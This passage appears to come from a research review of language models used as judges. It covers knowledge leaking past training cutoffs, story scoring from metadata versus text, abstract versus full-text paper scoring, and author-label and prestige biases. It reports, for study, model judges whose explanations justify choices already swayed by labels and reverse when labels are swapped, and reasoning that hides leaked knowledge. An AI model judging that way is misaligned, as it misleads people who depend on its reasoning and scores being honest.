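The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. They measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.25 for always answering 50%. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data ended a few months later, scored 0.136. On questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Leaked knowledge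 explains this pattern better than difficulty does.

The leak was hard to see in the models' reasoning because over 98% of the traces didn't refer to anything after the cutoff. Models trained to reason had slightly cleaner traces but a larger remaining gap (0.097 in Brier score, compared with 0.067 for the others). A judge that supports every score with a quotation may similarly have chosen the score for other reasons.

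Better instructions help somewhat. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that instructions to forget have both potential and limits, and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) offers an improved prompt that reduces leakage but "cannot guarantee true forgetting". All this evidence concerns facts and events. A literary reputation is vaguer than an election result, which could make it easier or harder to suppress. Until someone tests this on literary scores, banning prior knowledge is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't prove that a judge ignored that knowledge.

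### Default scores and crowded scales

If both modes return a category prior, their scores won't correlate within categories, so the researcher should check this first. The researcher can also replace the title with a description of the category, such as "a western from a commercial magazine, 1925". If the description gets the same score as the titles, the titles gave the judge no information about the individual stories.

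For content-only mode, the test needs stories that are unusual for their category, such as a machine-written story that blind readers prefer to most human ones. A judge that assesses the story's quality will score it well, while a judge that only detects machine writing will score it like other machine-written stories.

Crowded scores need a different test, because they can produce close agreement even if the judge considers every story individually. Wang and Zhou count the judge and validator as agreeing when their scores are within half a point of each other. The emotional scores of their pulp stories average 4.04, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If these scores are normally distributed, two pulp stories picked at random will have scores within half a point of each other about 86% of the time, so most pairs of different stories would also count as agreeing.

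To test for this, the researcher shuffles the scores within each category, so that each story's content-only score is paired with another story's metadata-only score, then calculates the average distance and repeats the process a few thousand times. If the real pairs are hardly closer than the shuffled ones, the agreement comes from the narrow range of scores. The range could be narrow because the stories are similar or because the judge avoids most of the scale, and the researcher can add damaged stories to find out which. In Moëll's study, the model gave four of the five literary passages exactly the same overall score in every run, near the top of the scale, but it scored damaged passages much lower, so it was able to use more of the scale.

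### Leakage between conditions

Information can reach a judge by routes that the researcher didn't intend. The judge may score the title in the same conversation where it has just read the story, or it may look up the text through a web search. Software can also add information automatically. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, a command-line tool for Claude passed the account holder's email address to the model, which quoted it when attributing a text that this person had written. For most of their experiments, they then queried the models directly rather than through a chat application or coding tool.

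If the text leaks into metadata-only mode, the judge's explanations should contain details found only in the text, such as the name of a minor character in an unpublished story. A researcher can make leaks easier to find by planting an odd detail in each text, say a green umbrella, and searching the metadata-only explanations for it. Scoring all the titles before the judge receives any text prevents this kind of leak. If the agreement weakens when every score comes from a fresh session, leakage was contributing to it.

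### SAGE's machine-written stories

Wang and Zhou's argument against reputation rests on the 20 machine-written stories and their uninformative identifiers. But the judge still gave these stories low scores without seeing the text. If the identifiers contained no information about the individual stories, something other than the stories' quality must have produced those scores. Their match with the content-only scores then isn't a case of the judge reaching the same assessment from two sources of evidence.

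Any explanation of why the scores agree between modes also has to account for why they differ between layers. If the modes differed by no more than 0.09 on each layer, the judge scored the emotional layer at least 0.7 points above the cultural layer for stories it had not read. For canonical and pulp stories, that gap is only about 0.2.

The scores may agree because the identifiers revealed machine authorship. If the author field read "Llama 3.1", the judge could have scored the story based on a low expectation of machine writing, perhaps passable emotion but little depth. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes attribution bias in how both people and AI systems judge literary style. A researcher could check this explanation by looking up the identifiers in Wang and Zhou's public catalogue, replacing any model names with invented human ones and scoring the stories again. A clear rise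 would show that the model names had lowered the scores.

Another possible explanation is a default score for missing evidence. SAGE's rubric reserves scores of 2.0 to 2.5 for "sparse evidence" and 1.0 to 1.5 for "no meaningful evidence". A judge that has to report what critics think, and finds no critics, might follow the rubric literally and choose a low score. That would fit the cultural and existential averages (2.55 and 2.59) better than the emotional one (3.36). Scoring blank identifiers, and invented titles with invented human authors, would show whether they get the same low scores on each layer.

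The existing data could also help to test whether the judge is using a default score. If it is, its confidence should be low and its scores for all 20 stories should be nearly identical. Wang and Zhou had the judge rate its confidence in every score from 1 to 5, but they don't report these ratings by mode. The cultural scores for the 20 stories have a standard deviation of 0.62 with both modes combined. If the metadata-only scores were all identical, the content-only scores would need a standard deviation of about 0.88, roughly twice the spread among the canonical stories. Wang and Zhou's public scores should show whether this is the case.

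The third possible explanation is leakage. Since lars76 supplies no titles, Wang and Zhou must have used something else, and the prompt that produced each story was available. A prompt reveals the story's subject and that a machine wrote it. An identifier taken from the story's first line would reveal part of the text. To test for leakage, a researcher could read the exact inputs and search the judge's explanations for characters or events that the identifier didn't mention. Even if the validator had access to the judge's conversation, that alone wouldn't make the two modes agree.

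The judge may also have given low content-only scores because it detected machine writing from the prose. Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written each of 860 documents. GPT-5.2, a later model than GPT-5-mini, reached an average accuracy of 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. If GPT-5-mini can do this even moderately well, the scores in both modes may reflect the same prior about machine writing, prompted by the style in one mode and by a model's name in the other. To check this, the judge could score human stories that blind readers rate as low as the machine-written ones. If it scores the human stories higher, it is probably marking the machine-written ones down for their origin.

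A researcher can look for the following patterns in a new study or in SAGE's public files. A study may show several of them.

| Pattern of results | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Content-only scores match blind experts equally well on recognised and unrecognised stories, and metadata-only scores match them where criticism exists | Both routes track quality |
| Content-only scores match blind experts much less well on unrecognised stories | Recognition |
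| Damage lowers the scores of famous passages much more than those of equally good unfamiliar ones | Recognition |
| The modes agree about categories but not about stories within them, and a description of the category scores the same as a title | Category prior |
| Shuffled pairs of scores agree almost as well as real pairs | Scores crowded into a narrow band |
| Metadata-only explanations mention details found only in the text, or agreement weakens in fresh sessions | Leakage |
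| Metadata-only scores rise when a human name replaces a model's name | Identifier that reveals machine authorship |
| Blank identifiers get the same low scores on every layer, with low confidence | Default score for missing evidence |

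## Comparing full texts with titles and abstracts

Wang and Zhou tested 100 stories, but research assessment offers far more evidence on how scores change with the input. Since 2024, University of Sheffield information scientist Mike Thelwall and several colleagues have used language models to score many thousands of journal articles, usually from the title and abstract and sometimes from the full text.

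An abstract is partial text, not metadata. Authors use it to summarise their question, methods and results, and usually to argue that the work matters. A judge that reads only the abstract therefore has some evidence, although that evidence is brief and comes from people who want a good score. This makes agreement between judgements from the abstract and the full text less surprising than agreement between judgements from a story's title and the story itself. Judging a paper by its title alone is closer to metadata-only mode, but these studies usually leave out the author's name.

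The usual standard of quality is the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels grade research submitted by universities for originality, significance and rigour, on a scale from 1* (recognised nationally) to 4* (world-leading). According to *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025), the 2021 results direct about £14 billion of funding. The REF destroyed individual articles' scores but published each department's results, so researchers often use a department's average as a proxy for the quality of its articles.

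### Two inputs for 73,489 articles

*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) compared the two inputs on 73,489 articles from 15 MDPI journals in the health and life sciences. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B each scored every article five times from its title and abstract and five times from its full text without references, producing almost 1.5 million scores in total. Unlike Wang and Zhou, Thelwall used the same instructions for both inputs, so a difference in the task can't explain a difference in the scores.

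| Model | Title and abstract | Full text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.456 | 2.605 | +0.149 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.690 | 2.944 | +0.254 |

Using the full text instead of the title and abstract raised the average score for every journal, by 0.10 to 0.18 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by 0.21 to 0.33 with Gemma 3. But the ranking of journals was very stable. GPT-OSS-120B's averages for the 15 journals correlated at 0.99 between the two inputs.

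That correlation provides almost no information about individual articles, for which Thelwall doesn't report a correlation between inputs. Suppose the scores within a journal have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of 5,000 articles then has a standard error of 0.004, while GPT-OSS-120B's journal averages from abstracts range from 2.21 to 2.69. The journal averages could therefore correlate almost perfectly even if the two inputs gave unrelated rankings of the articles within each journal. The order of journals also wasn't always the same. With Gemma 3, *Agronomy* ranked ninth from abstracts and fifth from full texts.

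To find out which articles scored higher or lower with the full text, Thelwall subtracted each article's full-text score from its abstract score and split the articles at the median difference. He then tested which words in the titles and abstracts were more common in one half. Because full texts generally scored higher, the half with relatively high abstract scores consists mostly of articles that gained less than usual from the full text.

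| Model | More common where the abstract did relatively well | More common where the full text did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | patients (29.7% against 24.5%), accuracy (4.8% against 3.5%), prognostic, neural, images | species (10.5% against 9.0%), food (7.9% against 6.6%), viruses (2.9% against 2.1%), intake |
| Gemma 3 27B | patients (31.9% against 22.2%), we (50.8% against 44.6%), cells (16.6% against 12.8%), pilot | soil (5.3% against 2.8%), yield (6.7% against 4.2%), fertilizer (1.4% against 0.6%), plant |

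The results were similar when the articles were grouped by topic. GPT-OSS-120B scored machine learning research relatively higher from abstracts and food quality research relatively higher from full texts. Gemma 3 scored randomised trials relatively higher from abstracts and articles on soil relatively higher from full texts.

Thelwall concludes that each model must be biased with at least one input, since two systematically different scores for the same article can't both be right. Without expert ratings, he couldn't determine which input caused the bias. For GPT-OSS-120B, some of the pattern may arise because full texts spread its scores over a wider range. It scored virus research high and patient research low from abstracts, and full texts widened the gap. A wider range can't explain Gemma 3's results, because the words "we" and "cells" were typical of its high-scoring abstracts, but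 articles using them scored relatively lower from full texts.

Thelwall doubts that complex research gains the most from the full text, even though such research is hard to summarise, because machine learning is complex and gained little. He suggests that models can't assess complex methods and rate them as good when a paper describes them at length. But that would favour the full text, which contains most of the description, so his explanation fits the machine learning results only if the technical terms in the abstract had already raised the score.

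### Which input comes closer to the experts

Smaller studies have compared both inputs with human scores. *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, 2024) used 51 of Thelwall's own articles, including some that journals had rejected or that he had never submitted. He graded them on the REF scale, kept the grades private and averaged ChatGPT's scores over 30 runs for each input. The scores from titles and abstracts matched his grades best. GPT-3.5-turbo's scores from titles alone matched less well but still had a correlation of 0.46 with his grades. The model often declined to score a title, and Thelwall left those answers out.

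He also cites an earlier test by Zhou and colleagues (2024), in which abstracts also did better than full texts for submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. After these results, researchers often used abstracts alone. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) scored up to 200 articles in each of the REF's 34 fields this way. In every field except clinical medicine, the scores correlated positively with departmental averages, from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. The correlation for clinical medicine was −0.12, and a partly new sample gave almost the same result. Even so, Thelwall and Yaghi wrote that scores based only on titles and abstracts "cannot be research evaluations".

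A year later, the same two researchers found cases where the full text did better. In *Evaluating the predictive capacity of ChatGPT for academic peer review outcomes*, Thelwall and Yaghi (2025) scored 250 submissions to ICLR and 250 articles from F1000Research, which publishes articles before peer review.

| Study | Texts | Correlation from title and abstract | Correlation from full text |
|---|---|---|---|
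| Zhou and colleagues | ICLR submissions | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Thelwall | 51 articles by one author | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Thelwall and Yaghi | 250 ICLR submissions | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Thelwall and Yaghi | 250 F1000Research articles | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Most of these differences are too small to show which input is better. With 51 articles, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.80, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.60 could easily be due to chance. With 250 texts, each correlation is still uncertain by about 0.1. The two studies of ICLR submissions used different models and reached opposite results, so the better input may depend on the model as well as on the kind of paper.

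### Equal accuracy without agreement on each article

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) used ratings that had never been public. Staff at the University of Sheffield's Information School had submitted 58 journal articles for internal review. Two colleagues reviewed each article, and a senior team agreed a four-level rating. The researchers removed all author and journal information from the PDFs, then had ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash score every article 30 times from each input.

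ChatGPT's scores correlated moderately with the ratings whether it received abstracts or full texts, and Gemini's correlated more weakly. No difference between inputs was statistically significant, so Langfeldt and colleagues doubted the earlier finding that abstracts work better for ChatGPT. With only 58 articles, the study could not have detected a small advantage for either input.

The study also lists ChatGPT-4o's average scores for each article, which allows an article-by-article comparison that the larger study lacks. Scores from both inputs correlate with the department's ratings at between 0.5 and 0.6, and with each other at about 0.75. Full texts scored about 0.4 points higher on average, but the increase varied widely. One article got 3.17 from both inputs, while another got 3.13 from its abstract and 3.90 from its full text. The increases have a standard deviation of about 0.2,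 whereas noise between runs would produce only about 0.1, because each score is an average of 30 runs.

Thelwall had found almost the same correlation, 0.754, for his own 51 articles and took it to mean that the full text makes little difference. But after 30 runs little noise remains to lower the correlation, so at 0.75 a fair number of articles must rank differently depending on the input. Scores from the two inputs can be equally accurate and still differ on which articles are good. A department that used the scores to choose between equally rated articles would sometimes choose differently depending on the input.

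Gemini's scores agreed more closely, but mainly because they varied so little. When it received the PDFs, 95.2% of its 1,740 answers were exactly 3.

The written reviews also changed little between the abstract and the full text. Langfeldt and colleagues measured the similarity of the reviews on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. For the same article, repeated ChatGPT-4o reviews of the full text had similarity scores between 0.92 and 0.97, and reviews of the abstract compared with reviews of the full text scored between 0.89 and 0.97. Some of this similarity arises because the models often repeated terms from their instructions, such as "internationally excellent".

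When ChatGPT was given only an abstract, it sometimes criticised the article for leaving out details that were in the full text. In one review, it asked for more on the sample size, participants and data coding, all of which the article described. Treating missing input as a flaw in the research may explain part of the 0.4-point gap. SAGE may have scored machine-written stories low because of a similar error, if it gave a default score when evidence was missing.

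### Why an abstract might be enough

Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models are guessing, because they can produce equally good scores without the full text. This doesn't quite follow, because a model that can do without part of its input may still use that part when it is there, as the experiments on natural language inference showed. ChatGPT-4o did respond to the full texts, since they raised some scores much more than others, but they didn't bring the scores noticeably closer to the experts' ratings.

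One possible reason is that a good abstract contains most of what determines the rating. Authors use it to explain what is new and why it matters, and for a published article, reviewers and editors have usually checked those claims. The full text mainly adds evidence of rigour. If this is right, full texts should help more with unreviewed papers, whose abstracts may make claims that the work doesn't support. The gain for ICLR submissions in Thelwall and Yaghi's study fits this prediction, but Zhou and colleagues' result for the same conference does not.

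Long inputs may also distract the model. Langfeldt and colleagues cite evidence that models often miss relevant information in long documents, and they suggest that a model may mistake a literature review's criticism of other work for a weakness of the paper itself. Selected sections might then work better than the whole paper. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, describe a 2025 study in which the introduction, results and discussion together were the most useful for predicting reviewers' scores for novelty, one aspect of quality, and the full text gave no improvement. If distraction is the main problem, it should shrink as models get better at using long texts. In Thelwall's 2024 study, abstracts already had only a marginal advantage for ChatGPT-4o, which can take in much longer texts than GPT-3.5-turbo.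 The models in all these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may gain more from the full text.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, varied the sections more directly by giving GPT-4o a paper about anonymity in decentralised computing in five forms: the title; the title and abstract; the title, abstract and introduction; the title and conclusion; and the full paper. They then asked it a set of questions about the paper. In their published example, the question was whether the paper had a strong research background and addressed an important problem. The answers based on the abstract, the abstract and introduction, and the full paper had essentially the same content, most of it from the abstract.

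Given only the title, the model praised the paper for its work on recognising names in Chinese text. It had taken this from the abstract of another paper in the same batch. The instructions made such leakage between texts more likely by telling the model not to answer "I don't know".

The example is weak evidence that models ignore the body of a paper. It concerns one paper and one general question, which an abstract is well suited to answer. The system also searched a database of five papers for relevant passages to put in the prompt, so the search, rather than GPT-4o, may have favoured the abstract. A question about the paper's proofs or experiments would have better tested whether the rest of the text mattered.

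### Complex sentences and claims to be first

One possible explanation is that models judge an abstract by how it is written. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) compared the style of 99,277 abstracts from the REF with the articles' scores. One of their measures was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses the length of sentences and words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs.

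More complex abstracts got significantly higher scores from ChatGPT in 23 of the 34 fields. They were associated with higher departmental average scores in only 9 fields, and with lower ones in 6. Every article from a department gets the same departmental average, so these averages would show weaker correlations even if experts favoured complex prose just as much. For six health and life science fields, Kousha and Thelwall also used scores that Thelwall had estimated himself for 500 individual articles per field. In clinical medicine, complexity correlated with ChatGPT's scores at 0.329 and with Thelwall's at 0.124. In public health, the correlations were 0.218 and 0.037. Some of this gap may arise because ChatGPT's scores average many runs and are less noisy than one person's judgement.

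Length had less consistent effects. Longer abstracts got higher scores in 22 fields and lower scores in 7. The correlation between length and score was −0.311 in clinical medicine, where journals often require abstracts with fixed headings. Similarly, in MDPI's articles, words from such headings, including "objectives", "materials" and "methods", were among the strongest signs of a low score from GPT-OSS-120B, while "we" was the strongest sign of a high one. A model may give these abstracts low scores because of their format or because of the kinds of clinical study that use it.

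Claims of novelty show the same ambiguity. Kousha and Thelwall searched 98,820 scored abstracts for 282 phrases such as "the first evidence" and "a novel approach", and found at least one in 17.5% of the abstracts. These abstracts scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher overall in each of the REF's four broad subject groups. The increase was mostly in originality. In health and life sciences, it was 0.116 points for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour.

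A model that responded only to confident language would probably have raised all three scores. The pattern suggests that ChatGPT responded to what the authors claimed, though it couldn't check the claim from the abstract. Papers that claim to be first may also really be more original. Compared with the departmental averages, ChatGPT ranked the articles with novelty claims more favourably in 33 of 34 fields. This is some evidence that it gives such claims more weight than experts do, but the averages don't show how experts rated individual articles.

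Experiments that change only a paper's wording can separate the effect of its claims from the effect of the work itself. Li, Hu and colleagues inserted exaggerated praise into the abstract and conclusion of one paper, and its average score rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100. That rise could be noise, because each version had only five runs and scores ranged from 85 to 92. Kousha and Thelwall summarise several larger experiments from 2026. In one, Kaneko repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 unaccepted manuscripts, trying to keep their meaning and using the models' own scores to guide the changes. Three models gave higher ratings, even though they received the full papers and only the abstracts had changed. In another, researchers rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their claims of novelty more assertive or more cautious. Assertive versions generally scored higher and cautious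 ones lower, although the effect varied between models.

These experiments show that wording can affect scores, but they don't show that wording accounts for most of the correlation with experts. Better researchers may also write better abstracts, in which case a model that rewards well-written abstracts will agree with the experts without assessing the research. Supplying the full text doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because the full text includes the abstract.

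### Predicting a rating and assessing the work

The input that best predicts expert scores may not be the one that lets a judge assess the work. Suppose two medical trials have identical abstracts, but the full text of one reveals that the researchers dropped the patients who got worse. A judge that reads only abstracts must give both trials the same score, apart from noise, even if its scores match expert scores well across thousands of articles. Scores from abstracts could still correlate better with expert scores because such flaws are rare in published work, or because the model misses them in the full text too.

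Less dramatic weaknesses in research are also hard to detect from the authors' own description. ChatGPT-4o gave the three articles with the lowest rating in Langfeldt and colleagues' study between 3.03 and 3.17, even when it had the full text. The human reviewers thought another article's results might be useful locally but not beyond, while ChatGPT credited the article with "considerable influence and practical implications". Authors rarely write that their findings matter only in one place, so a judge needs knowledge of the field to reach that conclusion.

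A score that predicts well may also stop doing so once people act on it. If a university ranks its articles by scores based on abstracts, authors can raise their scores by claiming more in the abstract, without changing the research. The correlations in this section come from abstracts that authors wrote for human readers.

Researchers can use damaged texts to test judges of papers, just as they can for judges of stories. They could insert a serious error into the methods of articles that experts rate highly and leave the abstracts unchanged. If the full-text scores stayed the same, the judge would have missed the error, even if its scores for the original articles closely matched the experts' ratings.

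## Measuring what names and labels add when the text is present

In practice, a judge often receives a text together with some sign of where it came from, such as a title page or a filename. Neither C nor M describes that situation, and their agreement doesn't show that the author's name has no influence. Suppose a judge with both inputs gives the name a weight of w and the text the rest:

score = (1 − w) × C + w × M

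The judge scores *The Metamorphosis* 4.2 from the text and 4.1 from the title and author, so the score with both present lies between 4.1 and 4.2 whatever w is. Even relying entirely on Kafka's name would hardly change it. The value of w matters more if Kafka's name is put on an unpublished story that the judge scores 3.0 without a name. If the name alone still scores 4.1, a judge with w = 0 gives the story 3.0, and a judge with w = 0.3 gives it 3.33.

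The label effect is the change in a text's score when its name or label changes but the text itself does not. Both versions include the full text and set the same task, so neither missing text nor a different question can explain the change. Labour economists have long tested employers this way, by sending out similar CVs under different names.

### One text under six filenames

Popov applied this design to four of his own unpublished texts: the chess overview, the exam answer, an assignment for a teaching certificate and a section of a planned book for general readers. He gave each text six filenames. One was "Document", two added a person's name (Chen or Sergey, his own), and three added the name of a chatbot (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing from 0 to 10, to one decimal place and without explanation. Popov made 10,944 calls,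 each in a new conversation.

The next table shows how much each kind of name changed the average score compared with "Document". The figures follow from the differences Popov reports.

| Judge | Sergey | Chen | Chatbot from the judge's own family | Rival chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

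Popov's own name raised the average score with all three judges. Chatbot names raised it with Claude and lowered it with Gemini, and the judges didn't consistently favour their own model families. Most of these effects were 0.2 points or less, which is too small to notice in a single score, because even the steadiest judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, varied by about 0.3 points either way between runs on the same text and filename.

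Also, an average shift can come from some scores changing while the rest stay the same. Claude gave one of three scores (3.5, 4.5 or 5.8) in 76% of its replies. If a label turned one in five of the 3.5s into a 4.5, the average of those scores would rise by 0.2.

The effects were much larger for single texts. Depending on the filename, the book section's average score varied by up to 0.39 points with GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.68 with Gemini and 0.85 with Claude. Claude's averages for the best and worst of the four texts differed by only 1.9 points, so the largest difference between filenames was almost half the difference between those texts.

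### Opposite effects that cancel out

The averages are small partly because the same label raised the scores of some texts and lowered those of others. The first column below compares Claude's scores under its own name with its scores under rival chatbots' names. The second compares Gemini's scores under "Chen" with the average of its scores under "Sergey" and "Document".

| Text | Claude: own name against rivals | Gemini: Chen against Sergey and "Document" |
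|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Book section | −0.56 | −0.23 |
| Chess overview | −0.49 | +0.08 |
| Exam answer | +0.75 | +0.17 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.01 |

All eight effects on single texts are statistically significant at the 1% level before correction for multiple testing, but Gemini's average effect of −0.01 is not. A researcher who saw only that average would conclude that the name Chen made no difference, although it lowered the book section's score by almost a quarter of a point.

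Popov therefore splits each label effect into two parts:

effect of label l on text d = a_l + b_ld

Here a_l is the label's average effect over all texts, and b_ld is how far its effect on one text departs from that average. The constant share of the label effects is

var(a) / (var(a) + var(b))

For Claude, the standard deviations of the two parts were 0.11 and 0.22, so the constant share of the variance was 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.048), or about 20%. For the other two judges it was about 60%. Four texts are too few to estimate this share well, and Claude's 95% interval ran from 10% to 88%.

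If a name always adds 0.2 points to a score, the researcher can correct for it by subtracting 0.2. The part of the effect that varies between documents cannot be corrected this way, because its size and direction for a new text are unknown until someone scores that text under several labels.

Popov's second study, with its 90 machine-written texts and 25,920 calls, gave more precise estimates. It also added the labels "v2" and "Catherine".

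| Judge | Constant share, 4 human texts | Constant share, 90 generated texts | 95% interval for the 90 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% | 64% | 59% to 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% | 18% | 13% to 26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% | 63% | 58% to 69% |

The shares barely changed, so the document-specific effects were not peculiar to Popov's four texts. With Claude, more than four fifths of the variation due to labels depended on which text carried the label.

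In the second study, all three judges scored texts lower under chatbot names than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. On Popov's own texts, Claude's average scores had been about the same under both kinds of name. Claude may treat labels differently on machine-written text, but an average over four texts with such large individual effects could also have changed by chance.

The judges also responded to who had actually written the texts. When the filename was "Document", GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts by its own family 0.34 points higher than its scores for other writers would predict, and Gemini scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher, while Claude scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower. These differences are larger than the average label effects and can arise without a label, since the judge can respond to the style alone.

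How the text reaches the judge can also change the label's effect. Popov could not attach real filenames through OpenRouter, the service he used to reach the models, so he wrote the filename into the prompt. His small check on pasted and uploaded text also varied the label. It used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the exam answer, and another Claude model opened the sessions.

| How the text was delivered | "Document" | Claude's name | Label effect |
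|---|---|---|---|
| In a prompt through OpenRouter | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
| Pasted into a Claude session | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
| Uploaded to a Claude session | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

Depending on the session, the same name on the same text helped, made no difference or hurt. Each session added its own instructions and tools, any of which could be responsible. This result comes from one text and one judge, but it is reason enough to measure label effects in the software that will do the scoring.

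### Human and machine authors

In *The human-authorship halo*, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin used explicit author labels, a more direct clue than a filename, and compared how people and models responded. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of these, and the evaluators chose whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's better matched the style. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw the two labels swapped.

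| Evaluators | AI version chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, judging versions by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The 13 models had no overall preference without labels, but with labels they chose the version presented as human-written about two times in three. Every model was more affected by the labels than the human participants were. Haverals and Martin found swings of similar size when they replaced the original labels, which named Queneau and GPT-4, with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", so Queneau's fame probably explains little of the effect. Crediting the machine version to "an award-winning AI" also produced swings of similar size.

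These large swings are hard to compare with Popov's average penalty of 0.12 points for a chatbot's name, because a label effect that hardly matters for grading can decide many contests between texts that are about equally good. Suppose two texts deserve the same score, a human name adds 0.12 points, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is typical of Popov's judges. The text with the AI label will then get the higher score 37% of the time. Swapping the labels raises that text's chance to 63%, close to the swing in the third row of the table.

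One of the styles, the lipogram, can be checked objectively because it avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". The published translation of Queneau's version never uses it, whereas GPT-4's version uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with correct labels and in 23 of 36 when the labels were swapped so that it appeared to be human. One model praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". Human readers chose it less often when the labels were swapped, 6 times out of 33 compared with 12 out of 31 with correct labels. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the human readers checked the rule and the models often didn't.

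The models also had to explain their choices, and swapping the labels often reversed the explanation. In the Cockney version, Queneau's translator respelled nearly every word to imitate the accent. One model praised this as a deep commitment to the dialect when the text was correctly labelled, while another called it "nearly incomprehensible" when the text was labelled as AI. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations, each from one model comparing the same two texts under correct and swapped labels. The two explanations favoured different texts in 30% of pairs where both cited the style's formal rules, and in 9% where both cited clarity.

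The reversed explanations show the limits of Wang and Zhou's rule that the judge must cite passages from the story. A judge can quote the same passage as evidence of authenticity or of caricature, depending on the name above it. The models in this experiment wrote their explanations after choosing, so they may have been justifying choices that the label had already influenced.

### Universities on the title page

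Most other label experiments concern scientific papers, where the label is usually the author's university. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the full text of 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They attributed each paper to an invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities, then compared every rating under a highly ranked university with every rating under a lower-ranked one.

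They recorded two kinds of rating. The first is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model considers most likely. The second is the average of all ten numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model puts 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 7, its whole-number rating is 6 and its weighted rating is 6.4. These are some of the results for papers that the conference had accepted:

| Judge | Rating | Higher-ranked university wins | Lower-ranked university wins | Tie |
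|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Whole number | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole number | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whole number | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weighted | 56.8% | 27.7% | 15.5% |
| Ministral 8B | Whole number | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Ministral 8B | Weighted | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |

Llama and Ministral show almost no preference between universities in their whole-number ratings, but a clear one in their weighted ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that safety training has hidden the bias without removing it. Rounding is a simpler explanation, since a shift from 6.40 to 6.45 leaves the whole number at 6 however the model was trained. The percentages also count every win equally, though a win can be as small as 0.01 points.

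Some differences were large enough to change a decision. With QwQ 32B as the judge, 21.4% of rejected papers crossed the acceptance threshold when attributed to a highly ranked university, and 17.5% did when attributed to a lower-ranked one. Every model more often gave the higher rating to an author with 100 publications in leading venues than to the same author with none. The author's gender had smaller effects, which differed in direction between models. Some reviews mentioned the affiliation openly. One cited the authors' affiliation with Carnegie Mellon University in a paper's favour, and Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

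To measure the prestige effect, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o mini assess ten papers from the journal *PNAS* under 40 invented author names. They assigned the invented authors to Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities in the same states. The model had identified who really wrote six of the papers, so the researchers changed titles and abstracts until it no longer could. The model gave 402,500 responses, sometimes as the journal's editor and sometimes as a reviewer.

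A less prestigious university lowered the quality score by about 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. That is at most one point on the study's 100-point scale, or 0.1 on Popov's scale. The editor's penalty ranged from 0.5% in the physical sciences to 1.7% in the social sciences, and it remained significant in all three fields after correction for multiple testing. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, an increase that is only just significant.

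Papers with no author did slightly worse than those with a named author, even one from a less prestigious university. Popov's judges also tended to score a file labelled "Document" below one with a person's name. A blind version is therefore not a neutral midpoint between a good name and a bad one, so a study needs at least two real labels to separate the effect of prestige from the effect of having a name.

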